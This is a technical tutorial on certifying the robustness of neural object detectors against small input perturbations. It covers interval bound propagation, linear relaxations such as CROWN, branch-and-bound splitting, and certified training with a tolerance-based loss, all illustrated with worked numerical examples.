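# Certified robustness of object detectors: interval bound propagation and training on perturbed features

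## What an object detector outputs and what a robustness certificate states

An object detector finds the objects in an image or sensor scan and reports a rectangular box, a class such as "car" or "runway", and a confidence score for each one. Neural networks now do this in driving, railways and aviation. But a change to the input too small for a person to notice can shift a box, change its label or make it vanish. Certified robustness methods aim to rule out such failures by proof. They compute limits on how far the detector's output can move under every disturbance of a stated size. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that needs the least computation, carries a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network. Certified training adjusts the network until the limits are narrow enough to be useful.

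### From a scan to a short list of boxes

A camera image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A lidar scan is a cloud of 3D points measured by a laser scanner. Many detectors first sort those points into a grid, often a map seen from above, so that the same kind of network can process them. The first part of the network, the backbone, turns the grid into feature maps, which are coarser grids whose cells hold numbers that encode patterns in one part of the scene. The head turns those features into boxes and scores. In the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), six feature maps of different resolutions feed one head for classes and another for box positions. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds SSD to be less sensitive to changes in its input.

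The head produces far more boxes than there are objects. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately small detector from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. It divides a 52 by 52 pixel image into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes in each cell, for 845 candidates in total. Each candidate consists of 25 numbers: four for position and size, one confidence score and twenty class scores. The position and size numbers are offsets that correct a fixed reference box, called an anchor, and a formula converts them into corner coordinates.

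Post-processing then discards candidate boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold and applies non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. The result is a short list of boxes whose length can vary between images.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For a predicted box b and a true box g,

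IoU(b, g) = area(b ∩ g) / (area(b) + area(g) − area(b ∩ g)).

Suppose a true box has corners (0, 0) and (3, 3) and a predicted box has corners (2, 2) and (4, 5). Their areas, taken from an example in *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), are 9 and 6. They share one unit square, so the IoU is 1/(9 + 6 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07. A common threshold for a correct detection is 0.5, which a box of exactly the right size only just reaches if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) shows a runway image on which a detector's box has an IoU of 0.89 with the true one. On a perturbed copy of the image, the IoU is 0.11.

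### Perturbations and the sets they come from

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input chosen to make the network fail, and an attack is the search for one. Lébé and colleagues write the attack as a maximisation, which finds the change within an allowed set that makes the attacker's objective as large as possible. The attacker may aim to erase boxes, invent boxes or cause wrong labels. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, follows the gradient in small steps that increase the objective, and moves the perturbation back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

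The most common set is noise of radius ε, in which every pixel may change independently by at most ε:

S(x₀) = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }.

Lébé and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, so their ε of 3 is not comparable to an ε of 3 per pixel. A brightness set adds one number to all pixels, and a contrast set multiplies them all by one factor. Cohen and colleagues write both of these sets with the number or factor fixed, so each set contains only one image. Running the detector once on that image would settle the case, so a certificate is useful only if the number or factor ranges over an interval.

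Radii also cannot be compared across different sets of perturbations. On a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, noise has 196,608 degrees of freedom, while a brightness change has one. With the same runway detector and bounding method, Cohen and colleagues certified 27.8% of the boxes at a noise radius of 0.0008, and 66.7% at a brightness change of 0.008, which is ten times as large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the noise radius is a fifth of one grey level in an 8-bit image.

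Some methods define the set at an inner layer of the network, where each value may change by up to κ. This feature-level set contains feature maps, not images, so a proof about it does not by itself show anything about changes to pixels.

### A claim about every input in a set

Let f be the detector, x₀ an input, S(x₀) a perturbation set and P a property of the output. A certificate is a proof that

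for every x in S(x₀), f(x) has property P.

*Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) uses this general form. If P is sufficient overlap, the claim is that the smallest IoU any x in S(x₀) can produce is at least a threshold t. Sampling cannot prove this, because the set contains infinitely many points. The claim covers only one input, one set and one property, so it does not extend to the next video frame or a slightly larger ε.

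Verifiers normally treat the network f as if it computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that bounds that are correct for the exact network can fail to contain the deployed network's outputs. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the operations, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed versions correctly.

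A verifier is a program that searches for certificates and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it eventually decides every case. Complete verification can require a lot of computation because the exact problem is NP-complete. Many verifiers therefore compute only a lower bound on the worst-case margin between the right class and the others. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes this approach for classifiers. A positive bound proves that the network is safe on the set of inputs being checked, while a negative bound leaves the question open. Randomised smoothing instead averages over many noisy copies of the input. Its guarantees are probabilistic, and the detector version that Lébé and colleagues describe needs 2,000 runs of the network for a single smoothed detection.

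### Failed attacks and failed proofs

Szász and colleagues give a reason not to read a failed attack as weak evidence of a proof. They call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A procedure that runs an attack and returns "true" whenever the attack finds nothing is complete in this sense, because an attack cannot find an adversarial input where none exists. But the procedure is not sound, because it also returns "true" for every network whose adversarial inputs the attack missed.

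It is not hard to make networks with counterexamples that strong attacks miss. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides test problems with counterexamples hidden from PGD and AutoAttack, two of the strongest attacks in common use. A sound verifier may return "unknown" on these problems but must never return "true". The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers, NeuralSAT, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, the last of which won the 2026 competition. Whether a certificate is valid therefore depends on the software as well as the theory.

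A box that fails certification may still be robust. At a noise radius of 0.0004 on runway images, Cohen and colleagues bounded the corners of the predicted box with CROWN, a method that tracks linear dependence between neurons. They then bounded the IoU in two ways, using the same network, images and corner bounds. Applying interval rules to each operation in the IoU formula certified 25.0% of the boxes, while computing the exact extremes of the IoU certified 97.2%. For nearly three quarters of the boxes, then, the first method failed to prove robustness even though no attack within that radius could have pushed the IoU below the threshold.

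In the competition, Ladner and colleagues award ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, give none for "unknown" or a timeout, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the input that causes it.

### Why detection is harder than classification

A classifier's prediction stays correct as long as the right class scores higher than each of the others. This condition is a short list of linear comparisons, which verifiers are built to check. Object detection does not fit this form in several places.

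Box coordinates are continuous and always move a little under perturbation, so someone has to decide how much movement counts as an error. The natural measure, IoU, is a ratio of products of minima and maxima, and Cohen and colleagues point out that it is not convex, concave or piecewise linear. Selecting among candidates adds another difficulty. Suppose two overlapping boxes have scores of 0.81 and 0.80. A perturbation that moves each score by 0.01 can reverse their order. NMS then deletes the box it would have kept, and the reported corners jump although neither candidate has moved noticeably. A proof therefore has to cover every box that could score highest for some input in the perturbation set. Loose bounds make this harder because they leave more boxes that could be selected than any real input would.

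Raviv and colleagues ran an existing verifier on a YOLOv5 model with 46 million parameters, using images shrunk to 64 by 48 pixels, and every attempt ended in a counterexample or a timeout. They obtained proofs only with much smaller networks and with the IoU test encoded as extra network layers. On these networks, the verifier certified runway and digit images at a noise level of 0.0001 and found counterexamples at 0.01.

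### What exactly one may certify

"The detector is robust" can stand for at least four separate guarantees, and a proof of one does not carry over to the rest.

| Guarantee | What must hold for every input in the set | Failure excluded |
|---|---|---|
| The object is still found | Some reported box corresponds to it, with a score above the threshold | Missed object |
| Its class is kept | The box on the object carries the right label | Misclassification |
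| Its box overlaps enough | IoU with the true box is at least t | Mislocalisation |
| No false box appears | Every reported box corresponds to a real object | Invented object |

Published work differs in which rows it covers. The competition's YOLO benchmark requires that at least one box still predicts the same object with sufficient confidence. It checks this on the raw network output, before NMS, and doesn't constrain the other boxes. Cohen and colleagues certify the overlap of the highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues cover the most rows, requiring exactly one box after post-processing, with the right class, a sufficient class score and an IoU above the threshold.

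Even under that last definition, the certificate from Brückner and colleagues does not exclude false boxes for the same network with ordinary NMS. They treat images with a single object and replace NMS with a rule that keeps only the top box, so the detector cannot add a spurious second one. They argue that this loses no generality, but they also note that where ordinary post-processing leaves several boxes, keeping only the top one can turn a wrong result into a right one.

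The fourth row also depends on the exact definition of a false positive. Raviv and colleagues count a box as a false positive if its class matches no object in the image and it does not overlap any object enough. Taken literally, this definition would not count a box labelled "car" on an empty stretch of road if the image contains a real car elsewhere.

### Clean, attacked and certified scores

The clean score is performance on unchanged inputs, the attacked score is performance under a given attack, and the certified score is the performance a proof guarantees over the whole perturbation set. For detectors, the clean and attacked scores are usually mean average precision (mAP), which combines the fraction of reported boxes that are correct with the fraction of objects the detector finds, averaged over classes. In mAP@50, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct.

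On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes, Lébé and colleagues measured an mAP@50 of 78.7 for an ordinary SSD on clean images and at most 2.6 under any of six attacks. Their modified detector scored 56.6 on clean images, 52.0 under an attack that aims to change labels, and 16.6 under PGD on the classification loss. All the attacks used the same perturbation budget, so the modified detector's true worst case is at most 16.6, and the 52.0 reflects the choice of attack more than the detector's robustness.

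A certified score errs in the other direction. Take one image and a yes-or-no property. If a sound verifier proves the property, it holds on the whole set. If it holds on the whole set, every attack confined to that set fails. So each image that counts towards the certified score also counts towards the true worst-case score, and each of those counts towards the attacked score. Averaging over the images gives

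certified ≤ true worst case ≤ attacked.

For a measure such as mAP, which ranks boxes across the whole dataset, a proven lower bound is at or below the minimum over all allowed perturbations, and the score under any particular allowed perturbation is at or above it. The certified and attacked scores bracket this minimum only if both use the same network, images, property and perturbation set, including the same ε.

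The width of the bracket depends heavily on the network. Brückner and colleagues tested two versions of a small YOLOv3 detector, each on 50 runway images with brightness changes of up to 0.3. For the version with max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small window, the verifier proved 15 cases, found counterexamples in 2 and ran out of time on 33, so the network's true worst-case score is between 30% and 96%. The verifier proved all 50 cases for the other version, which averages each window instead, because linear bounds represent averaging exactly.

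## How interval and symbolic bounds pass through the layers of a network

A verifier bounds a detector's output by starting from the perturbation set and computing each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. For each neuron, IBP stores two numbers, a lower and an upper bound. Symbolic methods instead store linear functions, which take more computation but usually give narrower bounds.

### Interval rules for each kind of layer

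Most of a detector's computation takes place in affine layers, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant: z = Wh + b. Convolutions belong here too, since they apply one small set of weights at every position of a feature map. Suppose each input hⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. A term wⱼhⱼ is smallest at lⱼ if the weight is positive and at uⱼ if the weight is negative. So let W⁺ be the matrix W with zeros in place of its negative entries, and W⁻ the matrix with zeros in place of its positive ones. Then

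lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

For z = 2h₁ − 3h₂ with both inputs in [0, 1], interval propagation gives [−3, 2]. Because h₁ and h₂ can vary independently, z reaches both ends of this interval, −3 at (h₁, h₂) = (0, 1) and 2 at (1, 0). The interval for each output of a single affine layer is therefore exact when the inputs vary independently within their own intervals.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use an equivalent form that halves the number of matrix multiplications. It describes each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The new centre and radius are

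μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the centre moves to −0.5 and the radius grows from 0.5 to 2.5, which is [−3, 2] again. For a convolution, the ordinary kernel slides over a map of centres and the kernel of absolute values slides over a map of radii.

The other layers of a typical detector have rules that are just as short.

| Layer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
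|---|---|---|
| Increasing activation f | f(l) | f(u) |
| Batch normalisation at inference, z = gh + c with g ≥ 0 | gl + c | gu + c |
| Average pooling | average of the lower bounds | average of the upper bounds |
| Max-pooling | largest lower bound | largest upper bound |
| Residual sum p + q | sum of the two lower bounds | sum of the two upper bounds |

The activation rule covers ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which many detectors use to turn a raw confidence value into a score between 0 and 1. An interval of [−1, 1] before the sigmoid becomes [0.27, 0.73] after it. If an activation is not always increasing, its values at the endpoints may not give the bounds. For example, zσ(z) has a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28, so the lower bound is that minimum whenever the input interval contains that point.

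Batch normalisation subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor g, and adds a learned constant. At inference all four numbers are fixed, so the layer is affine, and a negative g swaps the lower and upper bounds. In training the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images and the simple rule for affine layers no longer applies.

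Max-pooling is no harder for IBP than average pooling. But because a maximum is not linear, max-pooling causes problems for linear bounds, as in the runway tests by Brückner and colleagues.

The residual rule is valid but often gives wider bounds than necessary. If h lies in [−1, 1] and a block adds −h/2 to it, the sum is h/2, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but the rule gives [−1.5, 1.5].

Computing these bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes, or ordinary runs of the network. Gowal and colleagues also timed IBP training on a small classifier of handwritten digits. One pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and 2 minutes with an earlier method based on linear relaxation.

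### Why the intervals come out too wide

Let x lie in [0, 2], and let

h₁ = x, h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

When x is at most 1, h₂ is zero and y equals x. Above 1, h₂ is x − 1, so y stays at 1. The true range of y is therefore [0, 1]. IBP computes exact ranges for h₁ and h₂, [0, 2] and [0, 1], and then subtracts them to get [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. To reach the upper end, x would have to be 2 in the first neuron and at most 1 in the second.

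Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this the dependency problem. They illustrate it with a toy network that steers an aircraft, given an intruder's distance x in [4, 6] and approach angle y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference, a steering angle that must stay below 20. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by [0, 22], which is too loose to prove that it does. Simplifying the difference to x + 2y gives [6, 16], which proves it.

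Their verifier, ReluVal, exploits this by bounding each neuron with a lower and an upper linear function of the network's inputs instead of two numbers. In an affine layer, the functions combine by the same sign rule as the interval ends. A ReLU whose input is never negative passes both functions on unchanged, and one whose input is never positive outputs zero. If the ReLU's input can have either sign, the neuron is called unstable. ReluVal then replaces the lower function with 0 and, if the upper function can be negative, replaces it with its largest value. These constants are valid bounds, but they lose the neuron's dependence on the network's inputs. In their measurements, the symbolic functions cut the estimation error by about 86% compared with plain intervals.

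In the example with x in [0, 2], ReluVal's symbolic bounds bring no improvement. The input of h₂ is x − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, so the neuron is unstable. The function x − 1 is not a valid upper bound on the neuron's output, because at x = 0 it equals −1 and the neuron outputs 0. ReluVal's rule therefore bounds h₂ by the constants 0 and 1, and the bounds on y are again [−1, 2].

### Two lines around each ReLU

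A linear relaxation keeps the dependence that ReluVal drops. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The straight line through the two end points of the graph lies above the function, and any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 lies below it:

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2, or x/2 in terms of the input. The lower line is a(x − 1). Back-substitution now starts from the output and replaces each neuron by a line in the neurons before it, until only the input is left. Because h₂ enters y with a minus sign, the lower bound on y needs the upper line for h₂:

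y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0.

The upper bound on y needs the lower line:

y ≤ x − a(x − 1) = (1 − a)x + a ≤ 2 − a.

A slope of 1 gives the bound [0, 1], which is the true range, while a slope of 0 gives [0, 2], which is twice as wide.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which made this choice adaptive. CROWN picks the slope a that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is al²/2 on the negative side plus (1 − a)u²/2 on the positive side. The total is linear in a, so the best slope is always one of the extremes, 1 if u is at least |l| and 0 otherwise. In the example, u and |l| are equal, so CROWN takes slope 1 and the bound is exact.

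That success depends partly on how the rule breaks a tie, because slopes 0 and 1 leave the same area. If the second neuron is instead ReLU(x − 1.2), its input runs from −1.2 to 0.8. The area rule then picks slope 0 and gives an upper bound of 2 on y, although slope 1 would have given the true maximum of 1.2. The line that fits one neuron best may not give the best bound on the output, so later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN treat the slopes as variables and optimise them for the property being verified.

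In a deeper network the procedure is the same. At each layer, the sign of the coefficient that has accumulated so far determines whether a neuron contributes its upper or its lower line. At the input, the whole network has become one linear function Ax + c that bounds the output from below, and another that bounds it from above. The minimum of the first over the perturbation set has a closed form. For noise of up to ε on every pixel it is

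Ax₀ − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …) + c,

and for a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, ε multiplies the Euclidean length of A instead.

The sigmoid also fits between two lines. It curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the whole interval is positive, the line through the end points is a valid lower bound and any tangent is a valid upper bound. If the whole interval is negative, the line through the end points is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. If the interval contains zero, CROWN draws the upper line through the left end point and tangent to the curve on the positive side, and the lower line through the right end point and tangent to the curve on the negative side. It finds the tangent points by binary search.

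The adaptive slopes made a moderate difference. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, a predecessor that gives both lines the same slope. On a seven-layer classifier of small colour images, CROWN raised the average certified noise radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, but increased the computing time from 9 to 17 seconds.

Linear bounds can, however, be looser than interval bounds. For a single ReLU with an input in [−1, 2], the area rule gives the lower line a slope of 1, so the line falls to −1 at the left end, while the IBP lower bound is 0. This looseness can accumulate across a network. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier with IBP and checked it at a noise radius of 0.3. IBP failed to certify 10.7% of the test images, and CROWN failed to certify 65.3%. A verifier can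 compute both bounds and keep the tighter one, since both are valid.

### What symbolic bounds cost

The two lines around a ReLU depend on l and u, so CROWN first needs bounds on the input of every unstable neuron. It gets them by treating each inner layer as the output and substituting back from there. For L layers of n neurons and n_L outputs, CROWN takes time of order Ln²(Ln + n_L), compared with Ln² for a forward pass. It is therefore slower by a factor of roughly the number of neurons in the network, which makes full CROWN bounds too slow to compute at every training step for a large model.

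The 2019 paper introduced CROWN-IBP, which avoids most of this computation. IBP computes l and u for all inner layers in one fast sweep, followed by a single back-substitution from the output to the input. The inner intervals are usually wider than CROWN's, so the lines fit less closely, but the final bound still accounts for shared inputs. The time falls to order Ln²n_L, or about one forward pass per output.

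Substituting back from every output takes little computation for a classifier with ten classes, but it may take a lot for a detector. The small competition YOLO from the previous section outputs 845 candidates with 25 numbers each, so bounding everything means substituting back from 21,125 outputs. Bounding the position of one box requires only four of these, but finding which box could score highest requires confidence bounds for all 845 candidates. IBP takes two passes in either case.

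Symbolic bounds can also be propagated forwards, as in ReluVal, with each neuron storing its coefficients for the perturbed inputs. The computation and memory required then grow with the number of those inputs, not the number of outputs. Each neuron would store 196,608 coefficients per bound for noise on a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, but only one for a brightness change.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended linear relaxation from feedforward and residual networks to arbitrary computation graphs, which IBP could already handle easily. Detectors need bounds that work on such graphs because their layers branch, merge and feed several heads. The framework also allows perturbations at any node of the graph, so the perturbation set can consist of changed feature maps instead of changed images.

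### LeakyReLU in YOLOv3

YOLOv3 uses a variant of ReLU that lets a small part of negative values through: LeakyReLU(z) = max(αz, z), with a fixed α between 0 and 1. Brückner and colleagues adapt the two lines to it. For l < 0 < u, the upper line again joins the end points of the graph:

upper(z) = ((u − αl)z + (α − 1)lu)/(u − l).

The lower line is az, where a can be anything from α to 1. According to the paper, earlier work set a = α. The paper instead sets a = α if u < |l| and a = 1 otherwise, and proves that this minimises the local relaxation error.

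The reason is the same as for ReLU. The area between the function and the lower line is (a − α)l²/2 + (1 − a)u²/2, which is again linear in a. With α = 0.1 and an input in [−1, 3], the old choice (a = 0.1) leaves an area of 4.05 and the new one (a = 1) leaves 0.45. The area between the upper line and the function is (1 − α)|l|u/2, slightly less than for an ordinary ReLU, so LeakyReLU is no harder to relax for the same input intervals. As with CROWN's slopes, the rule is optimal for each neuron, not for the final box.

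### The wrapping effect

IBP loses precision even in networks without activations. For example, a layer that rotates the plane by 45 degrees maps the square [−1, 1]² to a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around that square has a radius of √2. IBP passes this whole box, including its empty corners, to the next layer, which rotates it again. Eight such layers make a full turn and return every point to where it started, but IBP multiplies the radius by √2 at each layer, so its final box is 16 times too wide. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect, a term from work on rigorous solvers for differential equations.

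*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) shows that when each layer is a random rotation in n dimensions, IBP multiplies the radius of the box by about √(2n/π) per layer. With 100 neurons per layer, this factor is about 8. Starting from a radius of 1, IBP gives a radius of about 32,000 after five layers, while the smallest correct box has a radius of about 8.

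*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that shows where the excess comes from. For two affine layers without an activation between them, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, but IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the weight matrices, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. If the ReLU is removed from the earlier example, y becomes x − (x − 1), which is always 1, so the exact radius is 0, while the IBP radius is 2.

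Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the radius of the exact bounds to the radius of the IBP bounds. In randomly initialised linear networks, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. It reaches 1 only under strict conditions on the signs of the weights, and training with IBP pushes a network towards those conditions. Detector backbones are both wide and deep, so plain IBP is unlikely to prove anything useful about an ordinarily trained one.

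Where two affine steps follow each other, a verifier can tighten the bounds somewhat, without extra computation, by multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of a classifier. They subtract the weight rows of two classes and bound the difference in scores, instead of bounding each score separately and subtracting the bounds. This gave a small but consistent improvement. The same method works for comparing the raw confidence of two boxes when a detector's last layer is affine.

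Krukowski and colleagues tried two older techniques from rigorous numerics. Affine arithmetic writes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared variables t₁, t₂, … that range over [−1, 1], so affine layers add no error. It approximates each unstable ReLU by a line and represents the approximation error with a new variable. Dubleton arithmetic, which is also exact on affine layers, describes the set of possible values as a centre plus two transformed boxes. One box holds the linear part, and the other collects errors in a coordinate system chosen to limit wrapping.

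Dubleton arithmetic and affine arithmetic gave nearly identical bounds in the 2024 experiments. Their bounds were far narrower than IBP's on ordinarily trained networks, but the gap shrank on networks trained with IBP. The running time of dubleton arithmetic grows with the cube of the largest layer's width, and it was too slow even for a small convolutional network on colour images. Affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster.

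These results provide little evidence about whether affine arithmetic improves on CROWN, because the comparison covered only IBP and the outputs of 1,000 random samples. CROWN's back-substitution is also exact on affine layers. The authors believed their approach was the first to also guard its bounds against rounding errors, but ReluVal had already rounded every bound outwards in 2018.

The example with x in [0, 2] allows a small comparison. For affine arithmetic, the table uses the ReLU approximation that Krukowski and colleagues recommend.

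| Method | Range for y | What the computation grows with |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−1, 2] | nothing further: about two forward passes |
| Symbolic intervals (ReluVal) | [−1, 2] | number of perturbed inputs |
| Affine arithmetic | [−0.5, 1.75] | perturbed inputs plus unstable ReLUs |
| Back-substitution, lower slope 0 | [0, 2] | outputs (CROWN-IBP) or all neurons (CROWN) |
| Back-substitution, lower slope 1 | [0, 1] | the same |
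| True range | [0, 1] | |

### Splitting a problem that one pass cannot decide

If the bounds are too wide to settle a property, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called branch-and-bound, as the basis of most modern verifiers. The verifier first bounds the safety margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound does not prove the property and the verifier finds no counterexample, it splits the set into two cases and repeats the process on each. The verifier has proved the property once every remaining case has a positive lower bound.

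One way to split is by neuron. In one case an unstable ReLU has a negative input and outputs zero, and in the other it passes its input through. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so it needs no relaxation. In the example, the cases are x ≤ 1, where y = x, and x ≥ 1, where y = x − (x − 1) = 1, so a single split gives the exact range. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that N ReLUs can give up to 2ᴺ combinations of cases, so the order of the splits matters a great deal. That work trains a policy by reinforcement learning to choose the next neuron. A good early split often fixes the sign of other neurons too, which then need no split.

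The alternative is to cut the input region. If x in [0, 2] is cut into an even number N of equal pieces, IBP bounds y by [0, 1 + 2/N], which is [0, 2] for two pieces and [0, 1.1] for twenty. Wang and colleagues prove that the excess width shrinks at least as fast as 1/N for any network of this kind. In their aircraft example, cutting the range of the approach angle once narrows the interval bound from [0, 22] to [2, 20]. ReluVal chooses which input to cut by estimating how strongly each one affects the output. If the output only rises or only falls with some input, ReluVal checks that input's two end values instead of cutting it.

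Input splitting has two advantages over neuron splitting. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), it makes it easy to tighten the bounds at every layer, whereas splitting a neuron may leave the bounds of earlier layers unchanged. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that input splitting also works with any activation. Neuron splitting gives a complete verifier only for piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU and LeakyReLU. A sigmoid inside the network is still curved on each side of a split, so some relaxation error remains after every split.

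Splitting inputs scales poorly with their number, because cutting each of d independent inputs into N pieces produces Nᵈ boxes. For noise on the 256 by 256 colour image, halving every pixel's interval would produce 2 to the power of 196,608 boxes, and halving only one pixel's interval would hardly change the output bound. Verifiers therefore split neurons when the perturbation is noise. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls this far more efficient in high dimensions, but the worst case is still exponential in the number of unstable neurons.

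A brightness change adds the same value t to every pixel, so every perturbed image has the form x₀ + t. Halving the range of t narrows the intervals of all pixels at once, and therefore also those of the neurons in later layers. The range can be split into twenty equal parts, for example, with bounds computed separately for each. Because the perturbed images lie on one line through image space, only the activation patterns along that line can occur, and the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in t with a finite number of breakpoints.

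The single parameter also makes symbolic bounds tighter. If Ax + c bounds the output from below, noise can lower that bound by ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …), but a brightness change can lower it by only ε|A₁ + A₂ + …|, because positive and negative coefficients cancel. For example, a filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels to find an edge doesn't respond to brightness at all. Plain IBP loses this cancellation if it first turns the brightness range into an interval for each pixel, because the resulting box is the same as for noise of size ε. To keep the cancellation, the verifier has to treat x₀ + t as an extra affine layer and merge it with the first convolution.

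Brückner and colleagues' results fit this account. They combined back-substitution with branch-and-bound and ran 1,400 brightness and contrast queries on an SSD and a small YOLOv2, with radii from 0.01 to 1. All but three ended in a proof or a counterexample, which shows that one-parameter queries are tractable at this scale. The time still grew quickly with the radius, and for brightness changes on the SSD the average rose from 29 seconds at 0.01 to 731 seconds at 0.1. Some one-parameter queries on the YOLOv3 with max-pooling timed out. Brückner and colleagues did not test independent pixel noise on the SSD or the small YOLOv2, so their experiment does not measure how much harder noise would be.

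## Training on perturbed features with a tolerance-based loss

Interval bounds that start at a deep network's input pixels are often too wide to prove anything by the time they reach the output. One solution is to start the intervals at a layer near the output and train the network to keep them narrow. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, proposed such a method for regression, where a network predicts numbers instead of classes. A direct perception network takes a camera image and outputs quantities that a self-driving car needs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead or the curvature of the road. A detector's box coordinates are also numbers, so the same kind of loss can apply to them.

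### A tolerance around each label

*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression, unlike classification, has no natural margins, and defines an adversarial example as the allowed input that makes the output deviate most. This definition identifies the worst perturbation but doesn't specify how much deviation is acceptable.

Cheng sets the limit by giving each output a tolerance δ. It can come from a contract between a car maker and its supplier, or from the uncertainty of the labels themselves. In Cheng's quick trials, two attempts to mark the centre of the lane on the same 1280-pixel-wide image often differed by 10 pixels. For a prediction p and a label y, the error is

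e(p, y) = max(0, |p − y| − δ).

With a label of 600 and a tolerance δ of 10, a prediction of 592 has an error of 0 and a prediction of 615 has an error of 5. The tolerance loss squares these errors, sums the squares over the outputs and averages the sums over the training examples. If δ is 0, the loss is the ordinary mean squared error.

The formula is much older than its use in robustness. Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues (2000) credit it to Vapnik, who called it the ε-insensitive loss, where ε is a tolerance on the output rather than an input radius. Vapnik used the tolerance so that the fitted function would depend on only some of the training examples, whereas Cheng uses it to allow for perturbations. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) proves that minimising the unsquared ε-insensitive loss does not in general lead to the smallest squared error, and gives finite-sample bounds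 on the squared error for the squared version.

Cheng measures deviation from the label. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) instead averages a network's output over random noise and certifies that this average stays within a set distance of its value on the clean input. A lane network that outputs 640 for every image is perfectly robust by that standard, but under Cheng's definition it fails on every image where the lane centre is more than δ from 640.

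### From features to output bounds

For each training image, the network computes its features at the chosen inner layer. The training procedure then replaces every feature value zᵢ with the interval [zᵢ − κ, zᵢ + κ] and applies the interval rules to the remaining layers, which gives a lower bound L and an upper bound U for each output. The loss penalises any part of [L, U] outside the tolerance interval [y − δ, y + δ]. Standard software can differentiate all of these operations, so training can update the weights by ordinary gradient descent.

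If the chosen layer is the input itself, κ is a limit on pixel noise, the case that earlier certified training covered. Choosing a later layer makes the bounds tighter and faster to compute, because neither their looseness nor the computation they need then depends on how many convolutional layers come before it.

Suppose the chosen layer has two values, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, and the rest of the network computes

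h₁ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂), h₂ = ReLU(z₁ − z₂), p = 3h₁ − 2h₂.

The clean prediction is 7. With κ = 0.1, h₁ lies in [2.8, 3.2] and h₂ in [0.8, 1.2], so the bounds on p are [6, 8]. If the label is 6.7 and δ is 1, the tolerance interval is [5.7, 7.7]. The clean prediction lies within this interval, but the upper bound exceeds it by 0.3, so the loss is positive.

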